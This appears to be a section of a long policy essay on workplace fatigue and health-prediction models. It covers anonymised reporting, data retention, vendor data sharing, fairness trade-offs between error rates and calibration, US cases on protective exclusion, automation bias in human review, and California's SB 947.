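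The service should tell managers what a worker can't safely do and leave out the reason. Spain's Supreme Court took a similar view in December 2025, in a case about dismissing workers whom a company's prevention service had declared unfit. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a summary of national rulings, the service's report must explain the worker's specific limitations and not their illnesses. A manager told "no night shifts for four weeks" will still guess that something is wrong, but won't know whether it is insomnia, depression or a new medicine.

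Group reports are enough if the employer only wants to know which rosters or departments have a problem, but they can still reveal an individual's score. Suppose a team of eight has an average fatigue score of 52 out of 100. One person leaves, and the next report shows an average of 50 for the remaining seven. The first total was 8 × 52 = 416 and the second is 7 × 50 = 350, so the person who left scored 66. The calculation is exact only if the other seven scores haven't changed, but even an approximate score may reveal too much about that person.

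A minimum group size of five would not have prevented this, since both groups are larger than that. Rounding helps only if it is coarse. Even if the averages of 52 and 50 were rounded to whole numbers, the leaver's score must lie between about 58 and 74. If the employer rounds to the nearest ten, both reports show 50, which is consistent with any score from 0 to 100, but rounding this coarsely will also hide a real change of several points.

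Another method, differential privacy, adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution. At a common setting (a privacy parameter of 1), the noise would shift the mean score of eight people by 12.5 points on average, making the report useless. For 200 people, the shift would be only half a point. Small teams are therefore better served by infrequent reports that combine several teams and include only people present for the whole period. A company with eight employees should not expect any report on fatigue scores to be anonymous.

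### When a tired operator could kill someone

Employers have a strong argument for seeing individual data when a tired worker could kill other people. If only the driver hears the alarm, the decision to stop rests with the person whose judgement is most impaired, and who may lose money by stopping. In the Australian freight study, fatigue events fell much further once the company was also notified. Repeated events may also point to a sleep disorder that no single alert would reveal, and investigators will want the recordings after a crash.

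None of these purposes requires a manager to have a daily score for each driver. The dispatcher needs to know when a particular driver must stop immediately. Someone also has to watch for repeated alerts, and the occupational health service can do that. A route planner needs only the number of alerts on each route. The company can encrypt footage for crash investigations and require two people, one of them a worker representative, to unlock it.

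This arrangement greatly reduces what managers learn. Suppose 200 drivers each work 250 shifts a year, or 50,000 shifts in total. If each shift counts as one trip and alerts occur at the Australian fleet's rate before the alarms were active (3.74% of trips), the dispatcher would receive alerts about 1,870 shifts and learn nothing about the other 48,130. The wristband scheme would have given dispatchers a score every morning for every driver who took part, including those who had slept well.

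How much access danger to others justifies depends on the job. A haulier may need alerts about its drivers, but it has no similar reason to score its accounts staff.

### How long to keep the data

Amazon lost its appeal on data retention because it kept all its quality and productivity indicators for 31 days, whatever their use. CNIL said supervisors could use real-time data and selected totals, such as weekly ones, to help or reassign someone, and that weekly statistics were enough for assessment and training. The Council of State put the burden of proof on the company, which had not shown why it needed each indicator for so long.

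A worker who scans 100 items an hour, seven hours a day, 21 days a month leaves 14,700 timestamps in that month, while weekly averages of the same worker's speed would be four or five numbers.

How long an employer should keep data depends on its use. It can delete a dispatcher's alert at the end of the shift, while the occupational health service may need a few months of alerts to see a pattern. It should keep data from a pilot until the evaluation is finished. If the employer has acted on a flag, it should keep the score and the inputs behind it until the worker's time to challenge the decision has passed, because deleting them earlier would destroy the worker's evidence. During that time, only the people handling the challenge need access.

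Deleting data early also protects workers better than compensation after a leak. In December 2025, Denmark's Supreme Court rejected claims over a stolen laptop that held data on about 20,000 residents of a municipality. According to the same summary of national rulings, nobody had proved that anyone had opened the files or that the claimants had suffered harm. Workers whose stress scores were on a stolen laptop could easily lose their claims for the same reasons.

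### Who receives data outside the company

Employers may not know where their software sends workers' data. Researchers from Northeastern University and three other universities tested nine widely used monitoring products, including Hubstaff, Deputy and Time Doctor 2. They signed up as an employer, created worker accounts, logged in as an employee and recorded everything the websites and apps sent to other companies.

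All nine products passed on identifying details such as names, email addresses and employers. The researchers counted 121 instances, with recipients including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising company AppLovin. The products also sent information about online activity, such as IP addresses and pages visited, to 145 outside domains. Three of the nine could track a worker's precise location at any time, possibly after the worker had clocked out.

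The announcement of the study refers to "hundreds" of outside recipients, which seems exaggerated because several domains can belong to one company, as google.com and googletagmanager.com do. Some recipients may also have an ordinary role, such as Stripe, which processes payments. The researchers recorded what the products sent, but not what the recipients did with it. Still, it is hard to see why an advertising company should know who works where. The products mainly track time and schedules, so they also handle the kind of records an employer might later use in a fatigue model.

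The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* concludes that lawmakers should stop relying on notice and consent, and should ban selling or sharing worker data, keeping it indefinitely and collecting sensitive information. Its findings support giving up on consent, since workers can't meaningfully agree to transfers that nobody has clearly disclosed. But a ban on all sharing would go too far if it covered the companies that host an employer's data or run its payroll. A workable rule would let these companies use the data only to provide their service, and forbid them to use it for advertising or pass it on.

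Employers can protect workers' data without waiting for a new law. Before buying a product, an employer can repeat the researchers' test by creating an account for an invented worker and recording where the data goes. The contract can forbid advertising trackers and require the vendor to delete the data when the service ends. It should also settle whether the vendor may train its own models on the data, which is a separate purpose even if the vendor calls it product improvement. Small firms that want to test a model together can share their counts of correct and incorrect flags and non-flags without sharing workers' records.

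## Testing whether errors and burdens fall fairly

A model that predicts well on average can still predict poorly for older workers, women or people with a disability. Even a model that is equally accurate for every group can burden one group far more than another. To protect privacy during testing, the occupational health service or an outside tester can hold the data on who belongs to which group and give the employer only the error counts.

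### How unfairness gets in

A model usually works worst for groups with few people in its training data, and an average can hide this. If women are 5% of the exhausted workers in a test, a model that finds 80% of the exhausted men and 50% of the exhausted women still has an overall sensitivity of 78.5%.

Some sensors work worse on some bodies. The best-known example is the pulse oximeter, which hospitals use to estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) found that when oximeters read 92 to 96%, blood tests showed oxygen below 88% for 11.7% of readings in Black patients and 3.6% in white patients. By contrast, Bent and colleagues (2020) tested wearable heart rate sensors on 53 people and found no significant difference in accuracy by skin tone. Errors were about 30% larger during activity than at rest, however,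 which is a reason to trust a wristband less in a warehouse than in an office.

Cameras and microphones can fail in similar ways. In 2022 a Chinese motoring blogger complained that an Xpeng car's assisted-driving system had judged him to be asleep because he has small eyes. *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), a report for a US workers' rights group, says that software for scoring call-centre agents penalises accents and speech patterns it doesn't treat as normal, but gives no error rates. Few published audits break down the errors of workplace fatigue or burnout tools by group, so a buyer will usually have to commission one.

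A model's inputs can carry information about a trait that was left out of them. Resting heart rate rises in pregnancy, and some blood pressure drugs lower it. A gap of several months in payroll records often means parental leave. A model that uses such data can treat pregnant workers or parents differently, even if no field records pregnancy or parenthood.

Bias in the labels is the hardest to detect, because most tests treat the labels as the truth. If supervisors write up night cleaners for yawning but ignore it in office staff, a model that reproduces their notes perfectly will pass every accuracy test. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found label bias in a US health program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.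 Correcting this would have raised their share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Sick leave is a similarly flawed label, since workers who can't afford to stay at home look healthy in the records.

Burdens can also be unequal even when error rates are equal, because employers monitor some jobs and not others. Tung and colleagues report that workers of colour make up about 41% of US workers but between 49% and 92% of those in occupations such as delivery, home care and cleaning. If a company runs a fatigue model in its warehouse but not at head office, all the false alarms will fall on warehouse staff, however accurate the model is.

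### Equal error rates or equally reliable flags

Suppose a company uses a model to score 1,000 women and 1,000 men for exhaustion. The women work more of the split shifts, and 30% of the women are exhausted, compared with 10% of the men. For both sexes, the model has a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.70, like the Taiwanese fatigue model at its lower threshold. Exhausted women and men therefore have the same chance of being found, and rested women and men have the same chance of a false alarm. The model seems fair in that respect, but a flag is right 53% of the time for women and only 22% of the time for men.

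The company could use the Taiwanese model's higher threshold for the men. Flags would then be about equally reliable, but the error rates would no longer match:

| | Women | Men, same threshold | Men, higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exhausted workers flagged | 234 of 300 | 78 of 100 | 47 of 100 |
| Rested workers flagged | 210 of 700 | 270 of 900 | 38 of 900 |
| Flags that are right | 53% | 22% | 55% |

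With the higher threshold, the model misses more than half of the exhausted men, and a rested woman is seven times as likely as a rested man to get a false alarm.

No choice of thresholds avoids this conflict. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that holds for any model that flags some people and not others:

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − positive predictive value) / positive predictive value × sensitivity.

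The false positive rate is the share of unaffected people the model flags. The ratio of exhausted to unaffected workers is 0.43 among the women and 0.11 among the men. If flags are equally reliable in both groups, the ratio of false to correct flags is the same for both, so the false positive rates and the sensitivities (the shares of exhausted people flagged) can't both be equal. The company could have equally reliable flags and equal false positive rates only if the model flagged almost four times as large a share of the exhausted men as of the exhausted women.

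Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score can be calibrated in each group and also balanced in its errors across groups only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximately meeting these conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

An employer cannot predict perfectly, but it may be able to bring the base rates closer together. In the example, it could share the split shifts more evenly. If that reduced the women's exhaustion rate towards the men's, the conflict would shrink, and fewer people would be exhausted.

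### What speaks for each

The dispute became famous through COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants on their risk of being arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in a Florida county who had not been rearrested. COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants and 23.5% of the white defendants as higher risk, although race was not an input. The program's makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims were correct, which was possible because the overall rearrest rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

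Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair. In Long's example, the organisers of a caving trip want to exclude people over six feet tall, who would be in danger. They know only the length of each person's stride, so they exclude everyone whose stride exceeds a certain length. A man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. Since more men are tall, the rule might exclude 50% of the men and 20% of the women who could safely have gone. To equalise these rates, the organisers would have to turn away some women while accepting men who were just as likely to be too tall. Long thinks fairness requires a threshold that gives proper weight to everyone's interests, and a score that means the same for everyone.

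Requiring equal false positive rates looks even odder when being flagged benefits the worker. If flagged workers got a paid rest day, the company in the example would have to demand stronger evidence of exhaustion from women than from men.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, puts more weight on errors than on whether a score means the same for everyone. That consistency helps a decision-maker work out what to believe about a person, but fairness usually concerns how to treat people. Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the model is compounding an earlier injustice. She doesn't say that unequal errors are always unfair.

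Chouldechova shows that when a flag brings a penalty, the difference in average penalty between two groups of people without the predicted condition is the size of the penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flagged worker loses €100 in night pay and the men have the higher threshold, rested women lose €30 each on average and rested men about €4, even though a flag is equally reliable for both groups.

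Equal error rates are a poor target because an employer can reach them by making the model worse for the group it serves better, but a gap in error rates between groups is still a useful warning. In *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher distinguishes between using fairness criteria to evaluate a system and using them to constrain it, and evaluation is the better use here. An employer that finds a gap should look for a faulty sensor, a biased label or a bad roster before changing the model's thresholds.

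The error gap between groups that matters most depends on what a flag leads to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing missed cases when a flag only triggers a second look, and false positives when it leads to detention. For a score that a doctor interprets, calibration matters most. By the same reasoning, an employer should compare missed cases if a flag leads to a confidential talk with a nurse, and false positives if it makes the worker lose a shift.

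Many developers use a much simpler check, the "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls it crude and points out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. With one threshold for everyone, the company in the example flags 44.4% of the women and 34.8% of the men. The rule compares these rates without accounting for who is actually exhausted, and the result depends on what happens to flagged workers. If they lose a shift, the favourable outcome is not being flagged. The rates are then 55.6% for women and 65.2% for men, and the ratio of 85% passes. If they get a rest day, the favourable outcome is being flagged, and the ratio of 78% fails.

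### Excluding workers for their own good

Employers sometimes take work away from people to protect them from a predicted health problem. The worker may lose overtime pay, a promotion or the job itself, while the employer believes it has helped. Employers can also have less kind motives. El Bouchikhi and colleagues' list of abuses in the literature includes firing people, or denying them tasks and promotions, because a wellness device has revealed early signs of chronic disease.

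Two US Supreme Court cases show how hard it is to draw the line. Workers at Johnson Controls, a battery maker, were exposed to lead, which can harm a fetus. From 1977 the company warned women about the risk and let them choose whether to work with lead. In 1982, after eight employees with high levels of lead in their blood had become pregnant, it barred women from that work unless they had medical proof that they couldn't have children. One of the workers who sued had chosen sterilisation to keep her job. Another, a 50-year-old divorcee, had lost pay when the company transferred her. A third, a man who wanted to become a father, had asked for leave to lower his lead level, and the company had refused.

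The policy in *UAW v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* resembled a very crude predictive model that flagged every fertile woman as a future mother. According to Blackmun's majority opinion (1991), only about 9% of fertile women became pregnant each year, so about 91% of these flags would be wrong over a year. The Court would have rejected a more accurate policy too, because it ruled that an employer may exclude women only if their sex or pregnancy actually prevents them from doing the job, even if the employer means well or would face extra costs. It also ruled that decisions about future children belong to the parents.

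The Court also objected that excluding women diverted attention from the employer's duty to police the workplace. Lead also harms men's reproductive health, a point the union emphasised, according to *A Reallocation of Rights in Industries with Reproductive Health Hazards*. Removing the women would have left part of the danger in place. Justice White agreed that Johnson Controls should not have won at that stage, but thought avoiding lawsuits could sometimes justify such a policy, since a mother can't sign away her child's right to sue. After the ruling, the EEOC (1991), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, told employers to consider anyone able to do the job, whatever the hazards to a fetus.

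The other case concerned Mario Echazabal, who had worked for contractors at a Chevron oil refinery since 1972. Chevron twice offered him a job but withdrew the offer each time after a medical examination. He had hepatitis C, and the company's doctors thought that chemicals at the refinery would damage his liver. The second time, Chevron also asked the contractor to move him away from the chemicals or remove him from the site, and the contractor laid him off. In *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Echazabal* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an EEOC rule that lets employers turn away disabled people whom a job would endanger, even if they are willing to take the risk. But the employer must assess the individual, using good medical evidence. The Court said *Johnson Controls* was different because it concerned judgements based on the broad category of gender.

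When the case went back to the appeals court, Judge Tashima (2003) wrote that an employer assessing a risk must consider how long it lasts and how severe, likely and imminent the harm is. Chevron's doctors hadn't known what levels of chemicals Echazabal would face. One of his experts said a daily multivitamin contained a larger dose of some of them. Chevron had also given no weight to his more than 20 years at the refinery without injury. The court ruled that Chevron couldn't win without a trial, but didn't decide whether the job was safe for him. One judge dissented and thought the company had done enough.

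### Who may accept a risk

The Supreme Court's distinction between a category and an individual concerns the quality of the evidence and doesn't resolve the moral disagreement about who may accept a risk. Under *Echazabal*, an employer can refuse to give a man with a liver disease work that endangers only himself, if the evidence of danger is good enough, even though *Johnson Controls* lets a woman choose work that may endanger her future children.

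Serious arguments support letting the employer refuse. An employer that knowingly puts someone in a harmful job takes part in the harm, and a worker who needs the money may not be choosing freely. If the worker falls ill, the family and the public share the costs. But in a brief supporting Echazabal, the NCD (2002), a federal agency that advises on disability, defended disabled people's right to decide for themselves. Losing a job can also damage someone's health, and an employer that is allowed to turn vulnerable people away has less reason to make the work safer.

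I find the case for letting the worker decide stronger, as long as the employer has reduced the hazard as far as it can, the worker has honest information and nobody else is in danger. Blackmun noted that some courts had let airlines lay off pregnant flight attendants to protect passengers, and that two of those courts said the safety of the fetus was best left to the mother. Likewise, a trucking company may stop a driver who is falling asleep, but an employer shouldn't take a warehouse worker off overtime merely because a model predicts back pain.

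Predictive models make the evidence problem worse. A fatigue score describes how often people with similar records were fatigued. In *Echazabal*, the Court quoted a Senate report that rejected fears based on "averages and group-based predictions" as grounds for excluding disabled people. A model's flag alone is therefore very unlikely to count as an individual assessment, though it can be a reason to carry one out.

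Doctors also reason from what happened to other patients, so the contrast isn't absolute. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) links calibration to the reference class problem, which is that everyone belongs to many groups and their apparent risk depends on which group one looks at. Echazabal might have seemed in danger as a hepatitis patient but safe as someone who had spent 20 years at the refinery unharmed. In a good individual assessment, the assessor looks for facts that could overturn the first prediction, whereas a model uses only the inputs its developer gave it.

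The legal basis of *Echazabal* has weakened. The Court deferred to the EEOC's interpretation of the law under a doctrine it abandoned in 2024. Maatman and Palacios (2025), in *New York Federal Court Rules EEOC Early Right to Sue Regulation*, report that a federal judge found another EEOC rule incompatible with the law in July 2025. But the 2024 decision left earlier rulings standing, so *Echazabal* remains binding for now.

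### Adapting the job or the tool

Under the rule in *Echazabal*, an employer can exclude a disabled worker only if a reasonable accommodation can't remove or sufficiently reduce the risk. The employer therefore has to consider changing the job first, for example by giving someone with a sleep disorder fixed day shifts. Tashima also cites an earlier ruling against policies that keep employees off work until they are "100% healed", because employers with such policies don't assess whether the person could do the job with some changes.

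A flag doesn't show that a worker has a disability, since many flags are wrong and most tired people are not disabled. In the US, the duty to adapt a job covers limitations the employer knows about, and it usually begins when the worker asks for a change. British law also covers disabilities the employer could reasonably be expected to know about. Repeated flags, combined with absences or a remark about an illness, might meet that standard, but it is unclear whether a court would find flags alone sufficient.

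Ethically, the employer shouldn't wait until it is legally required to act. If a worker is flagged repeatedly, the occupational health service can ask them in confidence whether a change at work would help. Many useful changes, such as a later start, don't require a diagnosis.

Sometimes the disability itself triggers the flag, and the tool needs adapting. A camera system may classify a drooping eyelid as sleep, and a worker with diabetes may need pauses that a productivity model counts as idleness. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union raised a similar problem in a complaint it filed on behalf of a deaf woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit, a US software company. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning in an automated video interview run on HireVue's platform, and she was later advised to practise "active listening". Both companies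 deny the claims, and HireVue says Intuit didn't use its AI assessment.

### The order of the tests

An employer should run the tests in this order, because a failure early on can make the later results meaningless:

1. List who is monitored, who isn't, and what a flag costs or brings each group.
2. Compare the labels with an independent source, such as a confidential questionnaire, separately for each group. If supervisors record equally tired workers differently, the developer needs new labels.
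3. Compare the sensor with a more reliable measurement, such as video for eye closure. Count missing readings too, since a device that often fails to read someone can't protect them.
4. Get the four counts of right and wrong flags and non-flags for each group at the planned threshold. Decide beforehand which gap matters most and how large it may be.
5. Repeat this for combinations such as older women on night shifts. Chouldechova warns that equal error rates overall can hide differences within smaller groups.
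6. Once the model is in use, compare what happens to flagged workers. A supervisor may send one of them home with pay and quietly drop another from the overtime list.

If the gap comes from the model itself, making it more accurate is usually better than adjusting thresholds. Hellman suggests that a model may become both fairer and more accurate if it can use traits such as race or sex to weight other inputs. For example, a heart rate that suggests strain in one worker may be normal in a pregnant colleague. Such traits are sensitive data, so the employer should first try a better sensor or label, and take legal advice before using them.

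### Groups too small to test

Suppose a company has 12 disabled workers, four of whom are exhausted, and the model flags two of the four. The estimated sensitivity is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 93%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 78% to 60%, a test needs about 100 exhausted workers in each group. If 10% of workers are exhausted, that means about 1,000 people per group. Even if the model makes no mistakes on ten people, its true error rate could be as high as 26%.

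Pooling counts helps here too, and a vendor can pool them across many customers. Sensors are easier to test because one person supplies many measurements. An hour of video of a driver with a drooping eyelid contains hundreds of blinks, enough to show whether the camera can read that driver's eyes. The occupational health service can also ask workers who belong to small groups where the tool goes wrong, since they often notice errors before these show up in the statistics.

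Until there is better evidence, the employer shouldn't use flags to take pay or shifts away from people in an untested group. It also shouldn't assume that people in the group who aren't flagged are well, because the model may be missing them. The group needs another form of protection, such as a confidential questionnaire. A driver whose eyes the camera can't read could keep their route and get extra paid rest stops.

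## Deciding what may follow from a prediction

A flag can lead to an hour of paid rest or to dismissal. Which response is justified depends on how likely the flag is to be right, how much the response helps a worker who has the predicted condition, and how much it hurts one who doesn't.

### Matching the response to the evidence

On average, responding to a flag does more good than harm if p × B > (1 − p) × H, where p is the share of flags that are right, B is the benefit of the response when the worker has the condition, and H is the harm when the worker doesn't. This is the same as p > H / (B + H).

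If a talk with a nurse helps a fatigued worker ten times as much as it bothers a rested one, the employer can offer it to flagged workers as long as more than 1 in 11 of them (9%) are fatigued. If cancelling a night shift harms a rested worker as much as it helps a fatigued one, more than half of the flagged workers have to be fatigued. In a workforce where 5% are fatigued, 12% of the workers flagged by the Taiwanese model at its lower threshold are fatigued, and 37% at its higher one. Both figures are high enough to justify offering the talk but too low to justify cancelling the shift.

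The employer can change this balance by paying the driver for the cancelled shift. That lowers C, so weaker evidence is enough to justify the cancellation. B should include protecting the people a sleeping driver could kill, so a driver may have to stop work on weaker evidence than a clerk. B shouldn't include what the employer saves by dismissing a worker, because almost any dismissal would then seem justified.

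| Response | Burden on the worker | Evidence needed beyond the flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offering rest or a confidential consultation | Very small if the worker can decline | None, if the model has passed its tests |
| Changing the task or roster | Possible loss of pay, status or convenient hours | The worker's own account of the problem |
| Barring someone from a shift | Lost pay, unless the employer covers it | A check at the time, such as video of closing eyes or an alertness test |
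| Discipline | A lasting record and a less secure job | Proof of something the worker did and could have avoided |
| Dismissal | Loss of livelihood | Proof of serious misconduct, or an individual medical assessment and a failed attempt to adapt the job |

A fatigue flag isn't sufficient grounds for discipline, however accurate the model, because exhaustion isn't misconduct and a forecast concerns something that hasn't happened. If a driver ignores three alarms and keeps driving, the employer may have grounds for discipline, but the evidence is the refusal to stop, which the driver can explain or dispute.

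Employers also need context before they act on a flag about a worker's conduct. *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, mentions a company whose delivery drivers lost a bonus because its AI cameras penalised them when other cars cut them off. Even if a camera detected every close gap correctly, the company could still penalise a driver for a gap that another driver caused.

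### When a model advises the doctor

A confidential consultation is a mild response to a prediction, but it changes when a model supplies the advice. Six Dijkstra, Siebrand and colleagues (2020) explored this in *Ethical Considerations of Using Machine Learning for Decision Support in Occupational Health*, using a literature review and an invented case. They considered periodic health assessments, in which a professional measures things such as blood pressure and work stress, then advises the worker. In their case, the advice comes from a tool that has used data on employees at many companies to learn which interventions help people stay in work.

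Tom, a 54-year-old team leader at a car plant, is tired and has gained weight. The tool recommends exercise, a diet and a mental health intervention. Tom resists the mental health intervention because he thinks he is only tired from a recent reorganisation. He also fears for his job, since the company is short of money and selective about whom it employs. The health professional also doubts the tool's advice, would have proposed something different, and wonders whether to persuade Tom to follow it.

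The tool changes the professional's role most. Professionals used to combine research, experience and the client's wishes. Now they also have to understand how developers built the tool, judge whether its advice fits the worker, and explain any disagreement with it. The tool may also influence their own judgement, and Six Dijkstra and colleagues describe the consequences of this as unknown.

Workers become a source of training data as well as clients. Tom's colleague Jack is upset to realise that his results may have been used to train the tool. Tom can refuse the advice, but he may feel pressured to follow it, and neither he nor the professional can check the reasoning behind it. The employer pays for the assessments and normally sees only anonymous group results. Profiles of who benefits from which intervention could tempt the employer to keep some groups out of certain jobs because helping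 them costs too much.

Six Dijkstra and colleagues recommend involving workers, employers and health professionals in development, having research ethics committees check for profiling and function creep, and teaching professionals the tool's strengths and weaknesses. They deliberately leave open how to resolve the dilemmas they describe. In Tom's case, the professional's judgement should prevail, because the reorganisation is relevant and the tool may have no data on it. If several of Tom's colleagues also mention the reorganisation, the employer should look into it before sending anyone to a psychologist.

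The analysis is useful for spotting problems, but an invented case can't show how often professionals would give in to the tool.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it properly, or to miss problems because the computer didn't point them out. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, compared with only 59% for students whose usually reliable aid failed to mention those events. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong recommendations when accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it. A supervisor who relies on a fatigue model could likewise overlook an exhausted worker the model hasn't flagged.

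Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong prediction. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

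Neither experiment involved personnel managers, who may doubt a score because they know the worker well, or welcome a bad one because they dislike the worker. Some evidence from real work is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information.

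### What makes human review real

Reviewers need time to assess each flag, and the threshold largely determines how much they get. In a workforce of 1,000 where 5% are fatigued, the Taiwanese model would raise 324 flags at its lower threshold. A reviewer who spent a 40-hour week on them would have about seven minutes for each. At the higher threshold, the model would raise about 64 flags, leaving more than half an hour for each.

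Reviewers also need information the model didn't use, such as a conversation with the worker. Ideally they write down their own view before they see the score. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer shouldn't choose a review procedure by asking which one reviewers like.

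A reviewer must have the authority to reject a flag without asking the manager who wants the worker gone. Reviewers will soon learn to confirm every flag if the company blames them when a driver they cleared crashes, but never when they confirm a mistaken fatigue flag and a rested driver loses a shift.

Finally, the employer should record how often reviewers disagree with the model. In the Taiwanese data, 71 of the 132 flags were wrong, so a reviewer who rejected only three flags could have caught at most three of the 71 errors. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that the review is good, since some people distrust sound advice. The employer can check by having a second reviewer judge a sample of the same cases without seeing the scores. Keeping the record may also improve the reviews, because Skitka and colleagues found in a follow-up (2000) that students made fewer errors from relying too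 much on automation when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.

### California's SB 947

California has made human review a legal duty for the heaviest responses. The governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947 on the same day as AB 1883, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers systems that use machine learning, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement. Its main rules are:

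- An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone.
- If it relies primarily on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.
- When the employer announces the decision, it must give the employee a separate notice in plain language. The notice must disclose the system's role and the human review, name a contact, and mention the right to request a description of the data and the ban on retaliation.
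- On request, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the system used.
- Once someone has shown that the employer used a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system.

The California law allows an employer to rely mainly on AI when deciding to fire someone if a human corroborates the result. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the law too broadly, as a ban on relying on AI for that decision.

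The corroboration rule has a serious weakness because it lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. If a broken scanner records a false hour of idleness, a reviewer who checks the scanner log will find the same hour. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) compares this to marking a machine's homework with the machine's own numbers. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers that someone will need to look at evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews. That is good practice, but the statute makes those sources optional.

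Earlier drafts were stricter. The June version analysed by the Assembly committee required an independent investigation and banned employment decisions based on predictions of a worker's behaviour, beliefs or intentions, but the final law does neither. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that amendments also removed workers' right to sue under the law and gave them a description of their data instead of a copy of 12 months of it. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can still enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation.

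The law also leaves out lost overtime, which is probably the most common harm from a fatigue flag. A company can take a flagged worker off overtime without any review, unless a court treats that as discipline, a term the statute doesn't define.

### The veto and the two sides

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a predecessor, SB 7. In his veto message he accepted that these systems can harm workers, but objected to notification duties for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to a ban on using customer ratings as the main input, which could stop employers from rewarding good performance. HR Dive reports that he expected forthcoming privacy regulations to address other parts of the problem. The new bill dropped the restriction on ratings and the duty to notify workers before using a system.

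Unions and privacy groups argue that algorithmic management speeds up work until people get hurt, and that nobody should be punished for something a model only predicts. Their letter to the committee cites a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. The Eurobarometer figure is much lower, at 2% of decisions fully automated, although the surveys used different questions and covered different places. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the bill, presents the law as a way to ensure human control. That description is optimistic because the corroboration rule is weak.

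Business groups object to compliance costs, litigation and rules for low-risk tools, and fear that the law will discourage software that could reduce bias. CalChamber (2025) welcomed the veto and called for a "thoughtful, targeted approach", but later opposed the narrower bill too. In *Veto Request*, state senator Choi (2025) complained that SB 7 covered decisions in which a human already took part.

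The objection about low-risk tools had some merit against SB 7, but it is much weaker against the final SB 947, whose review and notice duties apply only to discipline and dismissal. Those decisions are high-risk however simple the software is. Choi's complaint also depends on a human taking a real part in the decision, and the experiments on automation bias are a good reason to check whether that happens.

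### The dilemma of knowledge

An employer can learn things from a model that would be wrong to ignore. If a haulage company's system flags a driver five nights in a row and the driver then crashes, the victims' lawyers will ask why nobody acted. In negligence cases, much depends on what the employer knew or should have known, and it isn't settled when a score counts as knowledge.

English cases on stress at work suggest when a prediction may oblige an employer to act. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that an employer must act when signs of impending harm are plain enough for any reasonable employer to realise that it should. A single flag with a 12% chance of being right hardly meets that standard, but repeated flags together with visible exhaustion might. The court also thought that an employer offering confidential counselling was unlikely to be at fault, but in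 *Intel v Daw* (2007) it held that counselling didn't excuse a company that had left an employee overloaded.

An employer that fears liability may be tempted to switch off the alerts or set the threshold so high that they rarely appear. This is a poor defence where employers are also legally responsible for risks they should have known about, and a haulier can know without a model that its night drivers get tired. An employer can, however, decline to buy an intrusive or unproven system and still protect workers through better rosters and a health service they trust.

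Another employer may over-react and send every flagged worker home. In the example with 1,000 workers, that would send home 285 rested people to reach 39 fatigued ones. *Hatton* gives employers little reason to do this for the sake of a worker's own health, because the court held that an employer isn't in breach for letting a willing employee keep working if the only effective alternative was dismissal or demotion.

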